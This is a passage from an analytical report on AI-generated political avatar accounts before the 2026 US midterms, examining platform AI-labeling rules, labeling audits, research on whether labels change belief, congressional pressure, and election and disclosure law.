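This kind of detection can work on a file with no record, but it can also mark a real person as fake. YouTube therefore lets creators overturn most of these labels by changing their answer to no, although dishonest creators can use the same option to remove correct labels. Creators can't overturn a label based on Content Credentials, YouTube's own AI tools or a manual review.

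### One video, from generator to feed

The example of Kelsey from Ohio, the invented avatar with the pickup truck and cap shop, shows where these routes fail. Suppose her operator generates a ten-second clip of her praising Trump.

The clip may never have had a machine-readable record that AI made it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 files from ten popular AI tools and found machine-readable signals in 15. The other two came from Luma, which added only a visible watermark. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that OpenAI's video app Sora attached Content Credentials, but the version for software developers did not. A business that makes avatars in bulk would probably use a developer version.

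If a clip does have Content Credentials, the metadata that records its origin, editing may remove them. When the operator adds a caption or music, the editing program may save a new file without the old metadata. This can happen without the operator knowing that the metadata exists. TikTok calls the loss of labels through editing and re-uploading a common problem in the industry.

When uploading a post, the operator skips the question about AI. The platform then checks the file's metadata for a record of AI use, but it may not be able to read the kind of record the file contains. IPTC (2026) explained the mismatches that an audit had found in March. Instagram seemed to read IPTC's plain tag but not Content Credentials, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Meta's image generator wrote only the plain tag, so TikTok and YouTube didn't recognize its pictures as AI-generated. Google and OpenAI used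 different versions of Content Credentials, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's.

As of March, YouTube carried over an AI disclosure from Content Credentials only if the record used version 2.1 or later and indicated that AI had made the entire video. If Kelsey's operator had spliced her into real rally footage, the clip might not have qualified.

The record can also disappear after the upload. The Post found that all eight platforms it tested removed the Content Credentials from its video, so anyone who downloaded Kelsey's clip and posted it elsewhere would start with an unmarked file. By September 2026 this had improved a little. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that signals readable by Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools survived, though most others did not. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI labels into downloaded files. These losses matter when avatars' videos move between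 platforms, as one did when Trump posted it on Truth Social.

Nobody has reported which of these failures affected the 304 TikTok accounts. Some operators may have removed the records on purpose, but the operators misspelled "president" in captions and don't seem to have been especially careful. They also may not have needed to remove them. In an audit published in October 2025, Indicator found that TikTok labeled only videos from its own AI tool. By March 2026, TikTok was labeling about a third of the files Indicator uploaded.

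If an account such as the shape-shifting brunette's had no label on any of its 37 videos, the operator probably made them all in the same way, and TikTok missed them all for the same reason. Chance alone can't explain it. If each video independently had a one-in-three chance of being labeled, the odds of all 37 going unlabeled would be about one in three million.

### What each company requires

The platforms' disclosure rules sound alike but differ in ways that matter for avatars. The table sets out the rules in TikTok's April filing, Meta's election plans and help page, and the version of YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* in force by October 2026. TikTok's guidelines still included its disclosure requirement in late September, according to *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

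| | TikTok | Meta | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| What creators must disclose | Realistic-looking people or scenes that AI generated or that someone significantly edited, including in still images | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but not images | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered |
| Where the label appears | On the post; the creator's own clear caption, sticker or watermark also counts | On the post if AI generated it; in a menu if AI only modified it | Below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts; in the description if the content isn't realistic |
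| Penalty for omission | TikTok may remove, restrict or label the post, depending on the possible harm | Unspecified "penalties" | For repeated omission, a label added by YouTube, removal of content or loss of ad income |

TikTok's rule fits the woman at the racetrack best because it explicitly covers realistic-looking people. Most of YouTube's examples involve real people, places or events, but the company also requires disclosure of a realistic scene that never occurred, which should cover her. YouTube exempts AI-written scripts, so the actors in the "ghost creator" videos did not have to disclose using them.

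Meta and TikTok also have different rules for AI voices. Meta requires a label on a reel with a realistic AI voiceover, while TikTok exempts generic text-to-speech narration unless the voice belongs to a recognizable person. An operator who put a synthetic voice over real pictures of a Trump rally would therefore need a label on Instagram but probably not on TikTok.

When the Times published its article, YouTube's labels were easier to miss than they are now. Under *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, the policy still in place at the end of April, YouTube put the ordinary label in the video's description. It said a more prominent label might appear on the player for sensitive subjects such as elections. Operators who disclosed that a political avatar was synthetic might well have received the prominent label, which gave them another reason not to disclose it.

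The penalties give creators little reason to label their videos as AI-generated, since TikTok may just add the missing label itself and YouTube penalizes only creators who "consistently" fail to disclose.

Under one rule, TikTok can keep a realistic video out of the For You feed before confirming that AI made it, if the video presents a matter of public importance in a way that viewers could misinterpret. That could apply to an avatar talking about the war in Iran, but it would be harder to apply to one who says only that Trump supporters have made a friend.

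### An account made of photos

Meta's exception for images matters a great deal for accounts like those of Jessica Foster and Emily Hart. In its February plans for the midterms, Meta (2026) said it required people to disclose photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio in ordinary posts. On its help page, Meta says explicitly that the requirement "does not apply to images."

So the operator of the Foster account had no duty to label a photo of her with Trump, however realistic it looked, and could not be penalized under this rule for leaving the label off. The account's videos were a different matter, as were the short ones that Sam made for the Hart account, at least on a plain reading. An operator who stuck to silent photographs could show an invented soldier every day for a year without breaking the disclosure rule. (Meta's identity policy would still apply, since it concerns the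 account and not the picture.)

Meta may still label an image if its systems detect that AI made it. Labels on a photo account therefore depend almost entirely on machine-readable signals, which Instagram was bad at detecting in early 2026. On 18 March, the day before Instagram removed the Foster account, Indicator reported a test in which Instagram labeled only 15 of 105 AI images.

Meta's rule for political advertising is much better suited to these accounts. According to Adgully's *Meta asks advertisers to disclose*, it covers photorealistic images as well as video, including depictions of "a realistic-looking person that does not exist". If Foster's operator had paid to run her picture with Trump as a political ad, they would have had to disclose that she was synthetic.

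On 1 June, Meta said it would use a new tool, "About this ad", to give people more information when it detects that an ad, including a political ad, was made with another company's AI tools. Advertisers must still disclose certain uses of AI themselves. The change did not affect the avatar accounts, which posted organic content rather than ads.

One reasonable argument for treating photos more leniently is that a rule covering every photo with an AI signal would include a huge number of harmless ones. Meta notes that an editing program may leave such a signal when someone merely resizes a picture or changes its color. But Meta could require labels only for photorealistic pictures of people who don't exist, as it already does for political advertisers.

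### What the audits found

Some researchers measure labeling by uploading AI-generated files and counting how many get a label. Others collect posts from the feed, judge which are AI-generated, and check those for labels. Uploading is a cleaner test because the researchers know where every file came from. But they usually upload files straight from the generator, and platforms probably label these more often than videos that an operator has edited first.

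The Post ran the smallest test, in October 2025. Its reporters made one video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

Indicator published a larger test the same month. Over three weeks it put up 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

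For its March 2026 audit, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with AI tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI to test labeling on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67% of the posts they received, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 (14%) and was the only platform that hadn't improved since October. Indicator found that whether a post was labeled depended on the AI tool, the platform and the device used for the upload.

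These results weaken Meta's reply to the Times, at least for content that carried a signal that it was AI-generated. Instagram failed to label some pictures from three of the best-known AI companies, including Meta, so evolving technology can't fully explain the missing labels.

By the autumn, Instagram had become much better at labeling AI content. On 21 September, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten AI tools to make photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded the files to four platforms and checked for labels a day later. Instagram had labeled 14 of 17 files (82%), TikTok 10 of 17 (59%), YouTube 5 of 8 (63%) and X 7 of 17 (41%).

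The researchers also used tools that Indicator hadn't, so it is fairer to compare results only for tools from the same three companies, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Instagram labeled all five of those files, TikTok labeled three of the five, and YouTube labeled one of two. TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files. YouTube missed OpenAI's video, although IPTC had reported in March that YouTube was labeling everything from OpenAI. One video is weak evidence that YouTube's labeling got worse, but it shows that YouTube can miss a signal in autumn that it recognized in spring.

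YouTube also labeled the video from Luma, which had no machine-readable signal. Its new detection software may deserve the credit.

The same team then collected 10,722 posts in late August by searching for political and social terms, including "trump" and "war", and for AI terms such as "madewithai". Three of the researchers examined a random 500, and in the 400 that came from the political and social searches, they found 43 realistic fakes that a viewer could mistake for real. Only 14 of the 43, or 33%, had a label from the platform's labeling system, whether the creator or the platform had added it. The fakes from both kinds of search had a median of 160,000 views.

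With a sample of only 43, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to nearly 50%. The researchers also marked a post as AI only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they couldn't identify as AI had AI labels. They were also checking the platforms against European expectations, so their findings don't directly measure how TikTok's American venture performs.

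Rijsbosch and colleagues also summarize an August 2025 study by the research group AI Forensics, which is closer to the avatar case because it examined TikTok accounts run largely by AI software. Fewer than half of the posts had any disclosure of AI use. The creators had labeled 30% and mentioned AI in the captions of another 12%, while TikTok had labeled 1%. If the pro-Trump avatars got similar treatment a few months later, almost none of their posts would have been labeled, because their operators did not disclose the use of AI.

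### Three billion labels

TikTok announced in July that it had labeled over 3 billion videos as AI-generated, according to ChannelX. The figure was 1.3 billion eight months earlier, so TikTok had added an average of about 7 million labels a day.

The number of labels doesn't tell us how many AI videos TikTok missed. If people had uploaded 4 billion AI videos by July, TikTok had labeled three-quarters of them, but if they had uploaded 30 billion, it had labeled only a tenth. TikTok hasn't published the total and presumably doesn't know it, since it can't count AI videos that nobody has recognized as AI. It could have added those 1.7 billion labels because its detection improved, or because people were uploading far more AI video while its detection stayed the same or got worse.

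The total also includes labels that creators added themselves, which made up 37% of the AI labels on TikTok in the August sample. TikTok could easily count these separately, because its labels already show viewers whether the creator or TikTok applied them. TikTok could also estimate how many AI videos it fails to label by having trained reviewers check a random sample of recent videos. The reviewers would miss some good fakes, but even an imperfect estimate would be more informative than reporting another billion labels.

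Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that over 330 million items on Instagram carried AI labels in 29 days of October 2024. Users saw those labels more than a trillion times and clicked on them or took some other action about 60 million times, or roughly six actions for every 100,000 views. People can read a label without interacting with it, but the low rate suggests that few will find a label that takes a tap to reach. In the August sample, 40% of Instagram's AI labels appeared only in the post's description.

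### Whether a label changes what people believe

Suppose every avatar video had come with a clear label. It isn't obvious that the videos would have been any less persuasive.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI label makes a message less persuasive, using 1,601 Americans. Each person read an AI-written message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about who wrote it. The researchers measured people's support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after they read the message.

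On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points. The AI label made almost no difference, although 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. Support in the AI-label group differed by 0.11 points from support among people who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). If the label weakened the message, it probably removed less than a fifth of the effect. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people rated the message or how willing they were to share it.

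Other experiments have found some effect on accuracy ratings. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a sample chosen to represent British adults, half of whom saw an AI label on the text they read. The label made the text seem less accurate but had little other effect.

Neither experiment is much like watching an avatar. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views, and their messages relied on evidence and expert opinion. Learning that an AI wrote an argument for paying college athletes doesn't change how good the argument is. But the woman at the racetrack offers no argument. She appeals to viewers as a real person who likes Trump and would like to be friends, and a label tells them she isn't real. Gallegos and colleagues expected that people might penalize AI more if it produced personal, human-sounding appeals.

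The avatars' viewers also started with different beliefs from the participants in that experiment. Among participants who saw no label, 31% already thought AI had written the message, and 30% weren't sure. Many people commenting on the avatars' videos seemed to think the avatars were real, so a label would have given them new information.

Deepfake videos continue to influence people despite warnings that the videos are fake, according to a 2026 study by Clark and Lewandowsky that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite. Similarly, a few of Sam's subscribers guessed that Emily Hart was AI-generated and supported her anyway. A label would probably do more to stop people from mistaking an avatar for a fellow voter than to change their opinion of what the avatar said.

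### Honest users and everyone else

Rijsbosch and colleagues note that users generally value AI labels and want them on all AI content. Labels also have practical uses that don't depend on persuasion. In November 2025, TikTok said it would test a setting that lets people see less AI-generated content in their feeds. The setting can only work on videos TikTok has recognized as AI.

The main objection to relying on self-disclosure is that only honest creators do it, and the evidence for this is fairly good. In the August sample, creators of posts found through AI search terms were often open about using AI, and those posts had labels much more often than the fakes found through political and social terms. Only one of the 43 realistic fakes in the latter group had a caption mentioning AI. Deceptive operators also have a commercial reason not to disclose, because some studies have found that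 AI labels reduce engagement. YouTube promises that a label alone won't affect a video's recommendations or income, but viewers may still like the video less.

Patchy labeling may help the people who ignore the rules. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research on the "implied truth" effect, in which putting warnings on only some items makes people find the others more credible, even after researchers explain how the labeling works. On a feed where cartoon cats and AI landscapes are labeled, Kelsey's lack of a label could make her seem real. It is uncertain how strong this effect is on TikTok or Instagram, but it gets worse as honest users label more of their AI content.

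The objection is strongest against self-disclosure and weaker against labels that platforms add themselves, because many deceptive operators are careless. Someone who copies a caption without fixing a missing space will often upload a file just as it came from the generator, and by September the platforms were labeling 61% of such files. If platforms read the standard signals more reliably, they would catch a good number of avatars, even if careful operators still got through.

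Viewers can't easily identify AI-generated content themselves. Over the summer TikTok launched a public detector, but EBU Spotlight reported that it recognizes only images and videos from tools owned by ByteDance. In August Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies, found six and fooled all but one. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) described tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, in which most chatbots also failed to recognize AI-generated content, sometimes including images they had made. They still failed after a California law began requiring AI companies to provide free detection tools. By October, Google's Gemini had also stopped putting a visible watermark on the images it produced in these tests.

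Shared scripts and other signs of spam may be easier to detect in a network of avatars than AI-made files are. The spam detection that TikTok said in July it would test could therefore catch operators whose AI content it had failed to label.

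## Rules on political content and the pressure from Congress

By August 2026, the Hart case had reached Congress. On 17 August, Congressman Kevin Mullin (2026), a Democrat whose California district includes Meta's headquarters, wrote to the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Eighteen other House Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, signed the letter. They called Meta's approach to the midterms "inadequate" and asked nine questions about it.

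### What the lawmakers asked

The lawmakers' second question is the most relevant to the avatar accounts. They wrote that Meta's published election policies "focus largely on paid political advertising" and asked which rules covered AI-generated political content outside ads and how long Meta took on average to remove it.

The charge is mostly fair. Meta's February plan for the midterms sets out detailed duties for advertisers. For ordinary posts, it has a paragraph about AI labels, a description of Community Notes (comments that users add to misleading posts) and a short passage on false voting information.

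The lawmakers cited Hart to show that a deceptive political persona no longer requires "coordinated state resources". Her case supports that claim, since Sam needed no more than an hour a day, but it is weaker evidence of slow enforcement. The lawmakers complained that Instagram "finally" removed her after millions of views, but Instagram banned the account within about two months, before any journalist is known to have asked about it. Hart's Facebook page, which stayed up for weeks longer, would have been a better example, but they didn't mention it.

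Their second question also gives no example of invented voters. Its three examples of AI-generated political content are deepfake videos of candidates, synthetic audio of officials, and impersonation accounts, all of which fake a real person. Meta could have answered in full on all three without mentioning invented voters.

Two of the lawmakers' later questions were more relevant to the avatars. They asked how Facebook enforces its real-name policy and whether it verifies anything, and what the people who run unpaid pages must disclose about who controls them. Frank answers might have explained how a medical student in India was able to run a page as an American nurse. The lawmakers also asked whether Meta requires political advertisers to disclose their use of AI. Meta had already said in February that it does in certain cases.

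The rest of the letter is about staffing, takedown totals, channels for election officials and whether paid influencers must disclose their income. The lawmakers also objected that AI could take over up to 90% of Meta's internal privacy and integrity risk assessments. Those assessments cover changes to Meta's products, so they have little to do with whether a moderator notices an individual account featuring a fake soldier.

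### No public reply

The lawmakers asked for answers by 18 September, more than six weeks before the vote. Neither Meta nor Mullin appears to have published a reply. Meta may have answered privately, but that would not have informed voters. Jackson (2026) reported for KQED, in *Bay Area Lawmakers Call Meta's Content Moderation 'Inadequate' Ahead of 2026 Midterms*, that Meta didn't respond to the press either.

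Meta was not obliged to answer, because the signatories belonged to the minority party in the House, which can send letters but can't issue subpoenas by itself. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that this changes on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Hendrix and Jackson keep a running list of the technology investigations that lawmakers have promised. The newest entries in late November were about the chipmaker Nvidia, so Mullin's questions will compete with other investigations for lawmakers' attention.

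### Meta's election rules

Kelsey from Ohio, the invented avatar in the pickup truck, might say in an unpaid Instagram video that Trump is the best president of her lifetime.

To run that video as an ad on Instagram, a campaign would have to complete an authorization process and add a "paid for by" disclaimer. Meta would then keep the ad in a public library for seven years. Meta also blocks new political ads in the final week of the campaign, because there may not be enough time to contest new claims. These rules don't apply to unpaid posts, so Kelsey's operator could post forty new videos a day during that week. If the operator paid to promote one, the ad rules would apply to it.

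Meta's fact-checking program did cover ordinary posts, but in January 2025 the company announced that it would end the program in the United States. More than 90 independent organizations had taken part, and the program continues in other countries. The loss matters, but probably less for avatars than the lawmakers implied. Fact-checkers can't rate the opinion that Trump is a great president. A fact-checker could have rated the video as fake, which would have reduced its reach, but only after noticing that Kelsey wasn't real.

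Community Notes replaced the program. To write notes, users must be adults in the United States with a verified phone number or two-factor authentication and an account in good standing that is more than six months old. Meta publishes a note only if contributors who usually disagree find it helpful.

This system might work better for avatars than for most political disputes, because "This woman is AI-generated" is a factual claim. Republicans and Democrats can both check it by looking at the flag that melts into her windshield. But a contributor has to spot the problem first, and the note would appear on only one video. It also wouldn't reduce that video's reach, as Mullin points out in the letter.

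There is little evidence on how often notes appear in time. The closest figure comes from X, whose system was the model for Meta's. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) relays a finding that 93.1% of false midterm claims had no note. The news agency that reported the figure didn't explain the calculation, and X may differ from Instagram, so the figure is only weak evidence that most misleading posts go without a note.

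Meta also enforces a ban on inaccurate information about when, where and how to vote, including in unpaid posts. Kelsey would break it by telling her followers that Republicans vote on Wednesday, but not by praising Trump. To act against her, Meta would have to use its rules on identity, fraud or AI disclosure, which aren't about politics.

### TikTok's and YouTube's election rules

TikTok has stricter rules than Meta on paid political content. It bans political advertising in the United States, and it bans paying creators for political content. Meta sells political ads and publishes who bought them.

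The ban doesn't apply to Kelsey as long as nobody pays her operator. If a political group sent the operator $500, the same video would break TikTok's rules. To enforce the ban, TikTok would have to learn about the payment, which would normally go through a bank or a payment app that it can't see. The problem dates back to at least 2021, when the Mozilla Foundation found influencers on TikTok with clear paid relationships to political groups, despite the ban. It's also hard to find out how TikTok's rules apply in such cases. When the news organization Wisconsin Watch asked whether one influencer's political videos required disclosure, TikTok didn't respond, according to PBS Wisconsin.

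TikTok also restricts misleading AI depictions of public figures, and this rule may have covered the avatar's attack on Gavin Newsom. The rule applies mainly to fakes that degrade politicians or link them to crimes. Kelsey's video depicts only a voter, who flatters the president. A video of a synthetic Trump thanking Kelsey for her support would be a better candidate for removal, because it would show a real person doing something he hadn't done.

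YouTube's election rules have long focused on a few specific harms, such as false information about how to vote, false claims about whether a candidate is eligible, and calls to disrupt an election. Google, which owns YouTube, also makes election advertisers verify their identity and disclose realistic synthetic content. An unpaid video of Kelsey praising Trump breaks none of these rules. To act against the channel, YouTube would need to show that it was spam or that the operator had not disclosed the use of AI.

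A political-content rule that covered Kelsey would need a way to single her out, and a ban on praising Trump is out of the question. The video is wrong because Kelsey doesn't exist, and it would be just as wrong if she were recommending a mattress. The gap in the political-content rules is therefore not simply an oversight.

### What influencers said to a fake consultancy

In October 2026, the news-rating company NewsGuard tested how readily real influencers would accept undisclosed political payments. It posed as an invented consultancy, R&H Strategies, and emailed 60 American political influencers. Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026) reports that NewsGuard offered between $750 and $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate, on the condition that the influencers not disclose the payment.

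Twenty-one expressed interest without objecting to that condition. Five refused and two asked questions about it, which leaves about 32 who apparently didn't reply. NewsGuard then held 12 phone interviews with interested influencers or their representatives, and nine confirmed they would post without disclosure. Three of those nine were talent managers speaking for clients, and one manager later disputed that the discussions amounted to accepting an agreement.

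The title of NewsGuard's report *Pay to Say* (2026) overstates the result by saying that 35% of the influencers "agree" to the deal. Thirty-five percent were interested, and 15% agreed when asked directly. NewsGuard had also tailored the offer to each influencer's politics, so it was offering them money to support a candidate they might have supported anyway. Still, nine people were willing to hide a payment, which is a lot for one round of emails from an unknown firm.

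The sting didn't test TikTok, because NewsGuard commissioned no videos and paid no money, so TikTok had nothing to detect. NewsGuard had good reason not to run a full test, which would have meant paying people to deceive voters just before an election. The sting therefore doesn't show whether TikTok could have told a paid endorsement from a sincere one.

NewsGuard didn't approach any avatar operators, as far as anyone has reported, but its results suggest why a client might prefer them to real influencers. Heather Overstreet, a conservative influencer in Missouri, told the callers that they were "technically not allowed to do that", cited her state's disclosure requirements, and then posted a recording of the conversation on TikTok. A campaign risks that kind of exposure each time it approaches a real person, but an operator who is already hiding behind an invented woman has little to gain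 from going public.

The money would be attractive too. Influencers with between 50,000 and 150,000 followers were the most receptive, and the platinum blonde whose video Trump reposted had 51,000. At NewsGuard's lowest price, her operator could have earned $750 for a video that probably cost $3 or less to generate. (NewsGuard chose its own prices, and a buyer might pay an avatar less than a known personality.)

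### What the law required

No federal rule requires influencers to disclose that someone paid them to support a candidate on social media, and only a few states have such a rule, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Under Federal Election Commission (FEC) guidance quoted by Vice, "virtually all paid political advertising on the internet" needs a disclaimer, but this seems to cover ad space that a campaign buys from a website or app, not posts on a creator's own account.

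Commercial posts face tighter rules than political ones. The Federal Trade Commission regularly acts against unlabeled product endorsements, but the FEC oversees political videos (Tani, 2026, *Senate Democrat's new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers*). An influencer may therefore have to disclose a payment from a toothpaste company but not one from a Senate campaign.

California goes further, with a 2023 law that requires creators to disclose paid political posts, though Jackson notes that it is difficult to enforce. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) reports that the state investigated undisclosed posts by influencers paid by Tom Steyer's campaign for governor and closed the case without fines. The paper also mentions bot accounts in India that posted interviews with Michigan voters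 for a fee. A state regulator would find those much harder to pursue, because in the Steyer case the campaign was known and the influencers were real people whom investigators could call.

Disclosure laws of this kind don't cover an unpaid avatar. Another California law, passed in 2018, probably doesn't cover Hart's account either. It bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote, but as passed, it defined a bot as an account whose posts are substantially not the work of a person. Sam chose Hart's opinions, made her pictures and posted them himself.

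Many states also have laws on political deepfakes, mostly written to protect real candidates. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two of California's. One conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what users post, and the other violated the First Amendment. A state that tried to force Instagram to remove Kelsey would face both obstacles, and it couldn't argue that she had damaged anyone's reputation.

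### The First Amendment and forced reporting

The First Amendment restricts the government and leaves private companies free to set their own rules. Meta can therefore ban all accounts of invented people from Instagram, but Congress probably can't order it to do so.

The closest precedent on anonymity comes from Ohio, where Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in 1988. She signed some of them "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state fined her $100 for leaving off her name. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio couldn't ban anonymous leaflets like hers. Courts have been much more willing to uphold rules that make people disclose who paid for campaign ads, so a law requiring disclosure of who funds the avatars has better prospects than one regulating the avatars themselves.

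Sam probably couldn't rely on the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreigners abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. But his American followers do, and in 1965 the court recognized Americans' right to receive political material from overseas.

The First Amendment also limits what the government can make platforms report. California's AB 587 required large social media companies to tell the state how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference. X sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court found that those requirements probably amounted to forced speech on controversial subjects. California can no longer enforce those requirements.

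In a footnote to the April filing that reproduces its guidelines, TikTok says it left out the disclosures about categories of content because of that case. The filing describes TikTok's moderation methods at length, but Californians can't learn from it how many posts TikTok acted against as foreign political interference in the second half of 2025. The ruling doesn't prevent TikTok from publishing the number voluntarily.

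Mullin's questions mostly avoid this problem because Meta can answer them without defining disinformation. He asked for the total number of takedowns on each of Meta's services and the size of its election staff. But a federal law that required figures for "political manipulation" could face the same objection as California's law.

### Two senators' attempts

On 16 March, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote to 17 companies, including Meta, Google and TikTok's US business, to request voluntary measures. Warner's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026) reproduces the letter, in which he asked platforms to check uploads for content credentials and watermarks, build detectors for files that had neither, and share what they learned with one another.

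Warner's most useful proposal for the avatar cases was a public database of AI-generated media that had broken a platform's rules. If TikTok had kept one, researchers could have checked which of the 304 accounts' videos the platform had acted on. Other parts of his letter fit these cases less well. He wanted better ways for victims of impersonation to report it, for example, but an account with an invented nurse doesn't impersonate a real person who could report it.

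In October, Warner, who was running for reelection, told reporters that he had sent 25 technology companies a "fairly testy letter" about their promise to remove or clearly label AI-generated election fakes. "They have hugely failed at this," he said (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*). His complaint is broadly consistent with the audits of AI labels. But many of the companies had made their election promises in a 2024 industry accord that mainly covered fakes of candidates and officials and false voting information, so a company could keep its promise without acting against Kelsey.

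In late July, Senator Adam Schiff of California announced two bills, which Tani described. The Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimers Act would require certain influencers' videos and audio posts to state that a political committee paid for them. The AI Ads Act would ban using AI to fraudulently misrepresent political candidates or committees. Neither appears to have become law.

By that description, neither bill would ban an invented voter. The first would apply to Kelsey if a political committee paid for her posts, but she would only have to disclose the payment and could still claim to be from Ohio. It wouldn't cover money from a business or a foreign government, or an operator who only wants to sell caps. The second would apply if she pretended to speak for a campaign, or perhaps if her operator attributed invented statements to a candidate. It wouldn't apply if she only said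 that she likes Trump, because that misrepresents no one but Kelsey.

Schiff was responding to paid influencers in the race for governor and to AI-made campaign ads in the Los Angeles mayoral race, so his bills unsurprisingly don't cover the avatars. A bill aimed at the avatars would probably have to focus on deception for money, or on one person posing as many people.

### The case for restraint

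Meta defends its lighter approach as a way to protect free expression. When Zuckerberg announced the end of US fact-checking, he admitted that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but added that it would also take down fewer innocent people's posts and accounts by accident. Mullin's letter quotes the admission and leaves out the second point. Meta estimated then that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, which would be hundreds of thousands a day if it was removing millions of items daily, as it said.

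On 17 October, 17 days before the midterms, Instagram mistakenly suspended the account of the No Kings Coalition, which organizes protests against the Trump administration. The suspension began at about 1:30 p.m., while the coalition was holding a national day of early voting. According to the No Kings Coalition (2026), the page was invisible for around an hour and a half, and its administrators couldn't get in for more than four hours. Meta admitted in an email that it had been wrong to take the account offline, and a representative cited "automated systems".

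The coalition asked Meta to guarantee human review within an hour of any automated action on midterm content. That would be expensive, but the case shows the risk of having Meta remove suspicious political accounts faster. A system that reacts to sudden growth and repeated slogans would catch some avatar networks, but also real movements when they are most active.

This supports careful enforcement, but it doesn't justify much of what Meta did with the avatars. Mistaken removals are most likely when software acts alone on weak evidence. The Foster account's million followers gave Meta reason to check it, and Meta also had a reporter's tip and a soldier whose uniform showed her first name instead of her last name.

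There is a separate argument for protecting people who speak under another name. A teacher in a small town may not want her pupils' parents to know how she votes, and AI now lets her post videos without showing her face. A ban on synthetic presenters would remove that option, while a well-funded campaign could still hire an actor. Sam asked for a pseudonym when he talked to WIRED, for much the same reasons.

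But inventing a life is different from using a pseudonym. The teacher hides her name but still speaks as one person with her own opinion. Hart claimed a job, a home and convictions that Sam didn't have, and her followers trusted her and gave her money partly because of those claims. The forty accounts in Kelsey's network would add another deception by making one operator look like forty voters.

A platform could allow the teacher's avatar and still act against the other two. It could require a label on the profile, let her keep her real name private, and prohibit secret networks of accounts and false claims about who she is. The teacher would lose some of her audience because of the label. The platform would also have to find out who runs the accounts that ignore the rule, which TikTok, Meta and YouTube have had trouble doing all year.

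## How much the accounts could have affected voters

Some of the avatars were online for three months or more before a platform removed them. How much that delay mattered depends on how many American voters saw the avatars and whether seeing them affected those voters. Nobody appears to have measured either. Research on earlier fake networks gives a rough idea of the possible reach, and experiments give an even rougher idea of the effect.

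### Followers, views and voters

The follower and view counts that the Times reported don't measure how many voters the accounts reached. Bots may have supplied some of the views, as they did for the Russian operators that Political Wire described. Some viewers lived abroad or were too young to vote. One person can also account for several views, and Sam designed some of Emily Hart's clips so that people would replay them four or five times.

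Follower counts can also understate reach, because TikTok shows people many videos from accounts they don't follow. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) cites earlier research that found only 30–50% of the For You feed reinforced a user's known interests, while the rest was new to them. So TikTok could easily have shown the woman at the racetrack to someone who had never watched a political video. View counts leave out some people too, such as those who saw the copy of an avatar's video that Trump posted on Truth Social.

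A false claim can reach people who never see the video it came from. In late October, a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI tools could also repeat an avatar's accusation against Gavin Newsom, though they would be unlikely to repeat an avatar's offer of friendship.

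Some commenters believed the avatars were real people, but their comments don't show what share of viewers believed this. Viewers who noticed the avatars were fake may have scrolled past without commenting, or may have commented to complain.

A rough calculation shows how much these problems matter. Suppose all 304 TikTok accounts posted 37 videos each, like the shape-shifting brunette, and each video got 6,900 views, the average in the Canadian network that Steel studied. That would be about 78 million views. If the typical viewer saw five of the videos, they reached between 15 and 16 million people. If the typical viewer saw 23, and half the views came from bots or people abroad, they reached fewer than 2 million Americans. (Five and 23 are roughly the averages for fake networks on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. The other inputs are guesses.)

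### What Meta's data showed about 2020

Those averages come from *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the best available study of the subject, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* 11 days before the Times article. The research team, which included Meta employees as well as academics, had a platform's own records of who saw what, which outside researchers almost never get.

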